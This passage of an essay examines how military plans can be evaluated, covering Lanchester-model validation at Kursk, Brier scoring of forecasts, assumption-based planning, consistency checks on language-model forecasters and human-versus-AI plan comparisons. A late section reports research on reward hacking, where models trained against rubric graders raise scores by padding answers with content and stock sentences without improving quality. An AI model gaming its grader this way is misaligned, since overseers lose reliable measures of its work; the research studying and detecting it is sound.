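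Their second charge, which matters more for judging plans, is that the models calculated losses in detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes hidden in the data. Some gave too little weight to surprise, speed and flank attacks, so officers who trained on them learned the false lesson that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers. Such a model would score the upstream crossing too low, because that plan depends on surprise.

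This affected senior policymakers. In 1989, NATO wanted to know the minimum force it needed to hold its front. Analysts gave answers ranging from 15 to 45 divisions and did not at first acknowledge that they disagreed. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use covered only how U.S. forces might defend.

### Testing models on Kursk and the Ardennes

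Researchers have since done some of the empirical work that Davis and Blumenthal wanted. Historians compiled daily records of strength and losses for the Second World War battles of the Ardennes and Kursk, and analysts used these records to test Lanchester's equations. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) describes the equations as widely used to calculate losses in models of warfare.

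Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) review the results in *Putting the art before the force*. Lucas and Dinges analysed the Battle of Kursk, counting only the forces that fought on each day. They found that the linear law accounted for 62 percent of the variation in daily losses, the log law for 54 percent, and the square law for 29 percent. Under the log law, a side's losses depend only on its own size.

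Lucas and Dinges then split the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending or withdrawing. Each of the three laws now accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. A rule that ignored the size of the forces and used only the average losses in each phase did about as well, so the equations added almost nothing once the analysts knew the type of fighting.

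Other choices gave worse fits. Lucas and Turkes could explain only about 10 percent of the variation at Kursk with any of the laws. One analyst chose the linear law for the Ardennes data, and another chose a mixture of the linear and log laws. Fricker concluded in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) that neither the linear nor the square law fits.

Pincombe and colleagues found one reason Lanchester's laws fit the fighting at Kursk poorly. The laws assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, but from the fourth day on, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many soldiers they had. German small-arms fire, measured in tonnes of ammunition a day and multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, did track Soviet losses closely, with a correlation of 0.89.

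This counts against models that use the equations, though not necessarily against simulators that follow individual shots. Few people have tested a whole simulation against a real battle. The US Army tested its Concepts Evaluation Model, which it no longer uses, against the Ardennes data. Lawrence (2019), in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, calls this one of the few actual validations ever done, apart from those by his own organisation, the Dupuy Institute.

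The Dupuy Institute tested its own model by simulating past battles with both sides' troops set to equal quality. From each result, it worked out what difference in quality would have produced the real outcome, then ran the battle again with that value. In the first run of Goose Green, a British victory in the Falklands War, the model predicted a draw. In a battle at Bir Gifgafa, the institute reports, the model first predicted an Egyptian win. It predicted the actual Israeli victory only after the testers gave the Israeli troops a quality value of 3.5, and its figures for casualties and distance advanced were still far off.

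The second run is hardly a test, because it uses the known result to set the model. Davis and Blumenthal wrote that models which allow for such factors can make sense of past battles, but that perhaps nobody knows the factors' values in advance, which is when a staff needs them to choose between two plans.

Forecasts made before a war are better evidence. Anderson, in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, finds that US Third Army's planners greatly overestimated the casualties and length of the 1991 Gulf War, while the Dupuy Institute's forecasts from historical data were far more accurate. This is a success for models with an empirical basis, but it is only one war, and a good forecast of total casualties doesn't show that a model can predict which of two plans would lead to fewer.

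More data would help only up to a point. Champagne and Hill point out in *Simulation validation with historic outcomes* that battles tend to happen once, so there is no spread of real results to compare with the simulated ones.

Some modellers respond by testing only the physical parts, such as whether a shell penetrates armour, and asking experts whether the rest looks realistic. The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* (2019) asks why an expert who can replace the validation could not also replace the model. This objection goes a little too far, since a model can add up thousands of small effects that no expert could. But if an expert's approval is the only evidence that a simulator models surprise correctly, the simulator's result for the upstream crossing is largely an expert rating.

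### Rankings that hold across assumptions

Davis and Blumenthal wanted people to keep using models, but to treat them less as "answer machines" and more as a way to organise what is known and explore what might follow. Similarly, Seehuus and colleagues want planners to use SWAP to learn what a plan depends on, so that they can prepare for its failure, rather than rely on statistics to find the best plan.

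A simulator can be useful even if nobody has validated it. Its users have to state their assumptions, and rival plans are at least tested under the same ones. It can also expose gross errors. If two of a brigade's battalions need the same road at the same hour, even a crude model of movement will show the traffic jam, whichever attrition law the simulator uses.

Comparing two plausible plans takes more than one set of assumptions. A single win rate is true only if everything in the program is true, from the range of the missiles to the habits of the enemy. Suppose an evaluator lists several sets of assumptions and gives each a probability. The chance that plan A is better than plan B is then:

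P(A better) = the sum of P(m) over every set m in which A beats B

Each simulation covers one set of assumptions. If plan A outperforms plan B under sets with a total probability of 95 percent, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that A is better without knowing which set is right. This holds even if A's win rate is 80 percent under some of those sets and 40 percent under others, as long as B's is lower under each.

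The square and linear laws in the Lanchester example belong to a family in which xᵖ − yᵖ stays constant, with p = 2 for the square law and p = 1 for the linear law. Plan A wins if p is above about 1.71. Between 1.14 and 1.71 both plans lose, but A leaves Red with fewer units. Below 1.14, B is better. In 1915 the Russian officer Mikhail Osipov, working from historical battles, proposed a value of 1.5 for large ones. With that value, A leaves Red with 18 units and B leaves it with 46.

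Two officers who disagree about the exact value of p can therefore still agree on plan A if both think it is above 1.14. The evidence from Kursk gives them reason to doubt that it is. Of the three laws, the square law fits Kursk worst, and the log law, which Pincombe and colleagues favour, corresponds to p = 0. Under the log law neither side ever runs out of units, so somebody also has to decide when a force gives up. But Kursk involved hundreds of thousands of soldiers and may be a poor guide to a fight between 100 units and 120.

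Huang and colleagues' seven plans are a more encouraging case. Plan 7 has the highest success rate against only one of the three defences, but its lowest rate is 73.3 percent, and no other plan's lowest is above 66.7. An evaluator who used only the first defence would choose plan 3, which succeeds half the time against the second. Plan 7 is the safer choice for a commander who doesn't know which defence the enemy has. This result is tentative because there were few runs and because a separate ranking in the same paper puts a "Plan 7" last without making clear whether it is the same plan.

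Simulations, like graders, can agree because they share a flaw. Davis and Blumenthal write that most or all of the large models of their day left out known but hard-to-measure effects of air power. Varying the numbers inside one simulator has the same weakness, because every run omits whatever the designers left out. A ranking of plans is strong support only if it holds when analysts change the assumptions that the plan's critics would challenge, including how the enemy thinks and how much surprise is worth.

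## Which parts of a plan can be checked against facts?

A simulated battle gives one result for a whole plan, so when the plan loses, an evaluator still has to work out which of its statements was wrong. An evaluator can also check the plan's statements one at a time. Some of them have ground truth even though the plan as a whole doesn't.

### Taking the bridge plan apart

Suppose the staff favors the upstream crossing because the boats will put 600 soldiers behind the defenders before first light, with acceptable losses. An evaluator has to check the different claims in this argument in different ways and at different times.

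| Claim | Kind | When and how to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty boats carry 600 soldiers in three lifts | Arithmetic | At once, by redoing the sum |
| The bridge can bear a seventy-tonne tank | Physical | Before the decision, from an engineer's survey |
| The upstream bank has no sentries | Present | Before the decision if a patrol can get there, otherwise from prisoners or captured records |
| The infantry reach the bridge by 4:40 | Forecast | On Thursday, if the brigade crosses |
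| The enemy's reserve takes two hours to arrive | Forecast | On Thursday, if the enemy sends it |
| Twenty deaths are an acceptable price | Value | The commander can answer, but no fact can |

Arithmetic and physical claims are the easiest to check. Evaluators who disagree can repeat the calculation or send an engineer to inspect again, and a mistake is a fault in the plan regardless of how the operation turns out. The feasibility tests that staffs use to screen plans largely check claims like these.

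Claims about the present also have a true answer on Wednesday night, but the staff may be unable to get it. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, classes the statement "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement, even though it looks like a fact, because analysts can only arrive at such a number indirectly. Answers also go out of date. If a patrol finds no charges on the piers at ten, the enemy could still place some before dawn.

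A forecast cannot be checked against facts until its outcome is known. Friedman writes in *War and Chance* (2019) that no known method can reliably project the results of military operations. An evaluator therefore has to wait for outcomes and then judge the forecaster across many forecasts.

An evaluator can check whether the staff applied the commander's values correctly, but no observation can settle the value judgements themselves. If the commander's guidance accepts at most 40 deaths and the staff's own estimate for the road assault is 60, the plan breaks the guidance. The commander decides whether 40 was the right limit.

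To check a plan's assumptions, an evaluator needs the plan itself, not just the order. US joint doctrine, as quoted in Marshall's *The Joker Is Wild* (2011), defines an assumption as a supposition about the present or the future that planners treat as true in the absence of facts. Marine Corps University's *Develop Assumptions* tells staffs to record their assumptions and to include them in plans but not in orders, "for assumptions become risk during execution." The order for the crossing will state that a battalion launches its boats at one in the morning but omit the staff's belief that the far bank was empty, so an evaluator who has only the order won't know to check that belief.

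### Scoring forecasts

Staffs usually write an assumption as a flat statement. If they also gave it a probability, an evaluator could score it later. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

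Imagine that two staffs gave probabilities to the same three assumptions before the brigade crossed upstream:

| Assumption | Staff A | Staff B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy's reserve stays put until the shooting starts | 0.9 | 0.7 | True |
| The bridge carries no charges | 0.7 | 0.4 | False |
| The first boats land unseen | 0.6 | 0.6 | True |

Staff A: (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.66 / 3 = 0.22

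Staff B: (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.41 / 3 ≈ 0.14

Staff B forecast better on these three assumptions, but three forecasts are too few to rank the staffs. If the bridge had been clear of charges, that fact alone would have reversed the ranking, with staff A scoring 0.09 and staff B 0.20. Even if staff B's probabilities were exactly right and the three events were independent, staff A would get the better score whenever the first two assumptions both proved true, which would happen 28 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.4).

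More forecasts would reduce the effect of luck, but not differences in difficulty. If an event's true probability is p, the expected score for a forecast of f is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term, the forecaster's error, is zero when f equals p, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. The first term depends only on how predictable the event is. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two meteorologists, one in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains, and one on Mount Washington, where the weather is changeable. Suppose the daily chance of rain is 1 percent in the desert and 50 percent on the mountain. A mountain forecaster who correctly says 50 percent will score 0.25, while a desert forecaster who says 10 percent, ten times too high, will score about 0.02 on average.

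Weather services can correct for this because they have long records of rainfall. A staff planning to seize a bridge has no such records, so nobody knows what score a skilled staff should get.

### Relative foresight

Friedman and Zeckhauser account for differences in difficulty by comparing people who faced the same question. They define relative foresight as a decision-maker's ability to anticipate the consequences of a choice, compared with others who had similar information. For example, forecasters who all predict the weather on Mount Washington face the same difficulty.

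The aim is a standard that needs neither value judgements nor guesses about what a rational person would have believed. Success rates are inadequate because they ignore what was at stake. Comparing a leader with an ideally rational one doesn't work either, because nobody can establish the probabilities and values the ideal leader would have used.

Many researchers instead use procedural tests, checking whether a leader considered several options, encouraged dissent and weighed the trade-offs. But President Anwar Sadat of Egypt was known for acting on instinct. In 1973 he decided to attack Israel, believing that capturing a small piece of occupied territory would make negotiations possible. Most of his advisers objected, and he dismissed a war minister who refused to prepare plans. His critics call the war a reckless gamble, while his admirers say he was exceptional because he ignored sensible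 advice. Evidence that good procedures lead to good decisions could settle the argument, but collecting it would require an independent measure of good decisions, which researchers lack.

Sadat showed better foresight than his advisers, since he expected more from the attack than they did and Israel later made concessions. According to one account, he put the chance of success as high as 30 percent. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. An adviser who said 5 percent would have scored 0.90.

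The calculation is clearest for the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, because officials gave President Obama numerical estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in it. Bin Laden was there, so the outcome, o, is 1 for every estimate.

| Source | Estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CIA team asked to be sceptical | 40% | 0.36 |
| Obama | 50% | 0.25 |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% | 0.16 |
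| Most other estimates | 70% and 80% | 0.09 and 0.04 |
| Head of the CIA's bin Laden unit | 95% | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.15 and the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread, is 0.14, so Obama's score is 0.74 standard deviations worse than average. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide by the standard deviation because advisers disagree much more on some questions than on others, and leaders' scores would otherwise depend on which questions they faced. They conclude that the raid counts against his foresight, even though it succeeded.

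That score depends on whose estimates the analyst counts. Friedman and Zeckhauser say there is a case for leaving out the sceptical team, whose job was to doubt. Without that team, Obama's score is about 1.4 standard deviations worse than average, nearly twice as bad as with the team included. The 70 and 80 percent figures stand for a cluster of estimates, and counting each official separately would change the score again.

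Whether bin Laden was in the compound was also a question about the present. It had a true answer all along, but the officials learned it only because Obama ordered the raid. If he had decided against it, they might never have been able to score their estimates.

The Afghan surge gives the opposite result. In August 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, supported by the other top commanders, asked for more troops. Obama questioned McChrystal's assumptions through months of meetings, and later wrote that his military advisers never convincingly explained why more troops would change the outlook. In December he announced that he would send 30,000 more soldiers. They helped to retake much important ground but did not contain the Taliban, and the surge is now widely regarded as a failure. Because Obama had been more pessimistic than his advisers, the failure counts in favour of his foresight.

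No one in those meetings is reported to have put a number on the chance of success, so this verdict relies on memoirs and journalists' accounts. Friedman and Zeckhauser trust Obama's account because in it he effectively admits approving a plan he doubted. However, a president writing after a failure might also want to seem to have foreseen it. Still, the long debate, and a leak to the press that put pressure on him to agree, are independent signs that his doubts were real.

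Friedman and Zeckhauser concede several limits. One forecast is weak evidence, because someone who correctly gives a policy a 75 percent chance of succeeding when others say 50 will still look worse than them a quarter of the time. Friedman and Zeckhauser count all decisions equally because they see no objective way to weight them by importance or difficulty. Leaders seldom use numbers, and analysts introduce errors when they translate leaders' words into percentages. Leaders also may not say what they believe. Obama, for example, could have said fifty-fifty to protect himself in case the compound turned out to be empty.

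A good forecaster should also revise a forecast as news arrives. Friedman and Zeckhauser would score each revision and average the scores, because rewarding improvement alone would favour people who started out badly wrong. The method can't rank leaders who had different advisers and problems, and it measures only one part of competence. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that strategy may still be "mostly an illusion" for anyone who insists on objective standards.

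An army could compare people's foresight more easily than a historian can. If five officers read the same file and each wrote down a probability for every assumption in every plan, a few months of exercises would produce hundreds of scores. The army could then tell which officers forecast well, though not which of them wrote the best plans.

### Assumption-based planning

Scoring works only on assumptions that somebody has written down. RAND developed assumption-based planning around the end of the Cold War to find the unwritten ones. Planners start with an existing plan and identify its important assumptions, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false. They then identify which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. Dewar later called the important assumptions "load-bearing" in the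 book *Assumption-Based Planning*.

At the bridge, the assumption that the enemy's tank battalion will stay put until the shooting starts is both load-bearing and vulnerable. If it moves early, infantry who have just climbed out of boats will have to fight tanks. The method asks for three things in response:

- A signpost is an event that shows the assumption is failing. Dewar and colleagues want it to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The sound of engines is a poor signpost, because the enemy can run engines to mislead the brigade. A column of tanks on the road to the bridge is better.
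- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. The brigade might stage a noisy false crossing somewhere else to keep the battalion waiting.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure. The first boats could carry anti-tank missiles.

Assumptions are hardest to find when planners don't know they are making them. Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a draft of the US Army's concept for future operations and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One of the eight was that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter militarily. To find what might overturn such assumptions, they asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after a thirty-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought were possible,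 and the experts didn't have to predict that any of them would happen.

Signposts were harder to define for politics than for technology. The Army also assumed that it would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, an assumption that could fail if the United Nations took over as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and Dewar and colleagues doubted that even seven in a row would be an unambiguous sign.

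Marshall, a retired general, objects that joint doctrine treats assumptions mainly as a planning matter, which could lead staffs to think they can stop managing assumptions once they have written the plan. He wants staffs to tie each assumption to the decision that depends on it, the information that would confirm or refute it, and a branch plan in case it is wrong. He cites Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914, which assumed that Britain would stay out of the war and that France would fall in six weeks. Both assumptions were about observable events, so anyone could have checked them by mid-September.

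There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar admits that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count, and offers examples instead. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The downturn came before the company had fully considered the point, so it was less surprised but not well prepared. Dewar and colleagues write that following a single plan over time can't prove a planning method's worth unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They settle for asking whether planners find the method useful, which is a weak test because planners may like a method that makes no difference.

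The method is more clearly useful to evaluators, because it produces a dated list of claims that later events can confirm or refute. A reviewer can also point out on Wednesday night that the crossing plan never mentions the enemy's tanks. But counting assumptions would be a bad way to score a staff, because a staff could list 200 trivial ones and still leave out the tanks.

### Consistency checks

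A reviewer can find some errors in a plan without checking any facts, because two of the planner's answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50 percent. If the same forecaster puts its chance of getting through the group stage at 40 percent, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through the group stage. Nobody can tell from the contradiction alone which number is wrong.

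Fluri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases. A novice could therefore catch the program in an error without knowing the right evaluation. Despite these errors, the program plays far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5, an early language model, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

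An evaluator can test a planner by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the brigade's number or the order in which the file lists the two courses of action. If the recommendation switches from the road assault to the upstream crossing, the planner has probably made an error, but a planner who puts the probability of charges at exactly one in three should value both courses equally and can recommend either. Comparing the underlying estimates is a better test. If the assault's score drops 15 points when only the brigade's number changes, at least one of the assault's two scores is wrong.

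The evaluator also has to be sure the change is irrelevant. Even swapping east and west throughout the file may put the sun in the attackers' eyes if they attack at dawn.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that advice from five language models varied in meaning far more than differences in wording could explain. The advice varied less once a specific incident had narrowed the range of reasonable responses. Several responses to a crisis may be defensible, so inconsistent advice is weaker evidence of error than conflicting evaluations of the same chess position would be.

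Probabilities allow stricter checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules, one of which says that an overall probability must be the weighted average of the probabilities in each case. Suppose a staff says the road assault has a 90 percent chance of capturing the bridge intact if there are no charges and 10 percent if there are, and puts the chance of charges at 20 percent. The overall chance must then be:

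0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the staff briefs the commander on a figure of 85 percent, it has made a mistake that the commander can catch before anyone reaches the river.

Consistency may also indicate accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts had better Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. For some rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. But two answers can be made consistent by changing the correct one, and when the researchers built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to agree with one another, its accuracy didn't improve.

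Newer models do better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models it tested did very well on two simple rules, so the rules no longer separate good forecasters from poor ones. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still found conflicts between related forecasts, but improved both consistency and accuracy by examining the model's reasoning when its answers conflicted.

A planner can pass every check for consistency and still be wrong. For example, a staff can estimate a 2 percent chance that a bridge is rigged with demolition charges and use that figure correctly throughout the plan, but the enemy may still blow up the bridge.

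### Forecasts about the plan nobody used

A leader can also forecast accurately and still choose badly. Obama's critics can accept that he judged the surge's prospects better than his generals did, and then ask why he approved it. His defenders can reply that the stakes justified a long shot. The accuracy of his forecast doesn't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about values and about how the alternatives would have turned out.

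The alternatives the commander rejects are the bigger problem. Before the commander chooses, the staff makes one forecast for the road assault and another for the upstream crossing. If the brigade goes by road, nobody can ever score the forecast for the crossing. Paleka and colleagues allow for this in their notation by letting a conditional question resolve to "None" as well as to true or false.

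A staff can therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still choose badly every time. Suppose it always gives road assaults a 70 percent chance of success and crossings 50 percent, and so always recommends the road. Over many operations, 70 percent of the assaults succeed, as forecast, and no crossing is attempted. If crossings would have succeeded 90 percent of the time, the staff has recommended the worse plan in every case, but its Brier score does not reflect this. An officer who favours the road can also understate the crossing's chances without risking his record. Similarly, in the Afghan debate, Vice President Joe Biden argued that a smaller counterterrorism mission would be more effective in the long run, but no one can score that forecast against what happened after the surge.

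An evaluator can still check part of the rejected plan. The case for crossing upstream depended on facts that didn't change with the route the brigade took, such as whether the boats reached the river by one in the morning and whether sentries were watching the far bank. If the staff recorded its claims about these separately, an evaluator can score them even if the brigade attacked by road. A staff that repeatedly expects sentries where there are none is probably rating its crossing plans too low. The evaluator can still only guess how the defenders would have reacted to an attack from behind.

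## What changes when a machine writes the plan?

Every difficulty described so far also affects plans that people write. There is no definitive way to check whether the brigade's staff is right about the bridge, yet armies let officers plan operations without first asking them to prove their plans are good. People who favour AI planning can fairly object that software shouldn't face a harder test. On this view, an AI tool only has to do as well as the staff whose work it takes over.

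Much of this objection is right. The commander has to use some plan on Thursday, and rejecting a machine's draft means relying on a human one, which may be weak. In the summer exercise of 1991, none of the division's plans lasted as long as its staff intended. Choosing between drafts also doesn't require an absolute grade, since a judge can find that one plan is worse than another without knowing how good either is.

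But the judge still has to compare the plans using the same pass rates, ratings, rubrics or simulators. A machine plan and a human plan with equal scores are equally good only if the score relates to quality in the same way for both. That relationship may differ if the program can write hundreds of options or has trained on the score.

### What a fair comparison needs

Uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI, are a good starting point. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, likens them to randomised trials in medicine. For planning, an army would want to compare three groups: staffs with their usual software, staffs with the AI tool, and the tool alone. It can't assume that staffs with the tool will do best, because in the experiment on protecting a simulated site, people with an assistant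 investigated fewer threats than people without one.

All three groups should get the same file. If a company first cleans the data for its tool, as happened in DASH-3, the staffs should get the clean version too, or the company's hours should count as planning time. The time officers spend checking the machine's output should also count.

Graders shouldn't know who wrote each plan. That takes more than removing names, because language models have a recognisable style. The organisers can put every plan into the same template, with the same word limit, then ask the graders to guess which plans came from a machine. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind.

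The organisers should also publish every plan, including the failures, and note how serious each failure was. A tool that omits a tanker aircraft in one plan in 20 may be more useful than one that routes a battalion through a minefield in one in 100.

Finding no significant difference would not prove that the machine's plans are as good as the staff's. Suppose graders score 20 human plans and 20 machine plans, and the averages are identical. The 95 percent confidence interval still runs from about 0.6 standard deviations in the machine's favour to 0.6 against it. If the two kinds of plan are truly equal in quality, the army needs about 63 of each to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out that the machine's are worse by half a standard deviation or more.

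Human staffs and a planning program can also have the same average error rate but different risks of many brigades failing at once. If ten brigade staffs each have a 5 percent chance of overlooking a certain kind of ambush, and they err independently, the chance that five or more overlook it is about one in 16,000. If all ten instead rely on one program with a 5 percent chance of having that blind spot, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten overlook it. In both cases, the expected number of brigades that overlook it is 0.5. Real staffs aren't fully independent, because their officers attended the same colleges, but they probably differ more than ten copies of a program do. An enemy who obtains the program can also search it for blind spots.

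### What officers bring besides the plan

A commander who has watched a planner through five exercises knows whether that planner tends to forget fuel or underrate the enemy. Five exercises are thin evidence of skill, but they help the commander look for mistakes in the right places. A program could have a much longer record, since an evaluator can give it a thousand problems in a day. But that record covers only one version of the program. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time to learn one model's habits before the next arrives.

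Officers are also accountable for their plans. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that automation doesn't change this, and that commanders and analysts must answer for errors even when nobody explicitly decided to strike a target. An officer who will have to explain a failure has a reason to check whether a culvert will hold a tank. An officer can also take responsibility for a machine's draft, but a signature is little evidence that the plan was checked if the officer had four minutes to read 40 pages.

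The staff that wrote a plan knows why it rejected the alternatives, which should help when the plan has to change. A trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gives some reason to worry about losing this knowledge when a machine writes the plan. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in which some students could use a language model. The students used it more readily outside their own specialties. One artillery officer was much keener to consult it when planning supplies or information operations, where he had more to learn but was also less able to notice its mistakes.

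A commander may reasonably prefer the human plan for these advantages when both plans have the same score, but the advantages don't show that it is the better plan. If the machine's plan is clearly better, they may not justify choosing the human one.

### Choosing one plan out of 300

The fastest tools in DASH-2 wrote about 300 options per problem. No staff can read that many carefully, so the software has to rank them by some score, such as a rubric grade or a simulated win rate, and show the staff the top few.

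Suppose that score and quality have a correlation of 0.3, and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. More exactly, the two are jointly normal, so that expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. Measure both in standard deviations above the average option. Then:

expected quality of the top option = correlation × expected score of the top option

The highest of 300 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top option's expected quality is 0.3 × 2.9, or about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. Anyone who takes the score at face value will, on average, expect about three times that. The top option also has a nearly one in five chance of being worse than average.

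Even so, 0.9 is a large gain. The best of three options averages only 0.85, so a perfect judge choosing from three would do no better than someone using this poor score to choose from 300. Adding options helps, but each increase helps less than the one before.

The last column of the table shows how the gain can disappear if one option in 100 benefits from a flaw in the score. Such an option always ranks first, although its true quality is one standard deviation below average.

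| Options | Score of the top option | Its expected quality | Its expected quality if 1 in 100 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 0.86 | −0.91 |
| 3,000 | 3.5 | 1.06 | −1.00 |

With three options, there is a 3 percent chance that at least one exploits the flaw. With 300, the chance is 95 percent, and the expected quality is 0.05 × 0.86 − 0.95 × 1 ≈ −0.91. The staff would do better to stop at about ten options. If they did generate 300, picking one at random would be much better than trusting the ranking.

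The 1 percent figure is invented, but flaws like this are easy to imagine. If a score leaves out cloud cover, plans that use cheap infrared weapons on overcast days may score highest. A human staff's comparison table has flaws too, but a staff that writes three courses of action has far fewer chances to produce one that scores well because of them.

An evaluator can't rule this out by measuring the correlation on ordinary plans. If only one plan in 100 exploits the flaw, a sample of 50 may not contain any. A more informative test is to have officers read a random sample of the top-ranked options and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping.

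The figures are also based on 300 independent options. If only 30 of them are really different, the expected quality without the flaw is closer to 0.6 than to 0.9.

### Training on the score

Ranking picks a high-scoring option from what the program writes, but training changes what it writes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An ordinary program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but for open-ended work, developers may have a second language model grade each answer against a rubric.

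*Reward hacking* means that a model raises its score without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model against one grader, then compared that grader's judgments with those of three leading models from different families. The score could rise without a matching rise in quality, partly because the training grader sometimes gave credit for rubric items that the other graders marked as unmet. Stronger graders substantially reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

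At other times the rubric left out important kinds of failure, and a stronger grader couldn't fix that. Graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, but graders without it preferred the model from before this training.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case with the same pattern, possibly from the same experiment. The grader with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but graders without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight depended on whether an answer included particular content, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and became less concise and less accurate. A model can meet some of the safety items just by adding a stock sentence telling the user to see a doctor.

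MA-Bench also mostly rewards answers for what they include. A planning model trained on a similar rubric could learn to end every brief with a list of dangers: the enemy's reserve may move early, the bridge may be rigged with explosives, the river may rise. It would earn points without working out which danger should change the plan. A word limit and penalties for mistakes would discourage this, but the model could still learn which phrases earn the most points per word.

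These experiments show that language models can learn to satisfy a rubric at the expense of quality, but none of them trained a model to write plans, so they don't show how serious the problem would be in military planning. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a military project that further trained a model on operational manuals and military documents to write courses of action for a battalion. This method teaches a model to write like the documents instead of rewarding it for a high score. The tool showed promise on some scenarios that senior military professionals had written, but its outputs were inconsistent, which is a different fault from reward hacking.

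Officers learn to please graders too. Staff college students soon discover what their instructor likes, and some write it whether or not they believe it. But an officer may get a few dozen grades in a year, while a model in training can get hundreds of thousands, so the grader's mistakes have many more chances to shape what the model writes.

As a remedy, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes having ordinary programs check as many items as possible and showing the grader only the evidence it needs for each of the others. That would work for the boats, since a program can count lifts and minutes, but not for deciding whether the crossing is worth the delay. The model would still be learning some grader's taste in the part of the plan that matters most.

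Researchers can also practise catching the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how a model comes to exploit a known bias planted in its grader. An army could plant one in a planning rubric, for example by secretly giving extra points to any plan that mentions helicopters, and see whether its reviewers notice how often helicopters appear. In any case, officers who have never seen the rubric should judge the finished model's plans.

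### What did AI do in Operation Epic Fury?

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, planned and coordinated strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons to strike each one. Maven helped Central Command strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the Pentagon's count, the total reached 13,000 in 38 days.

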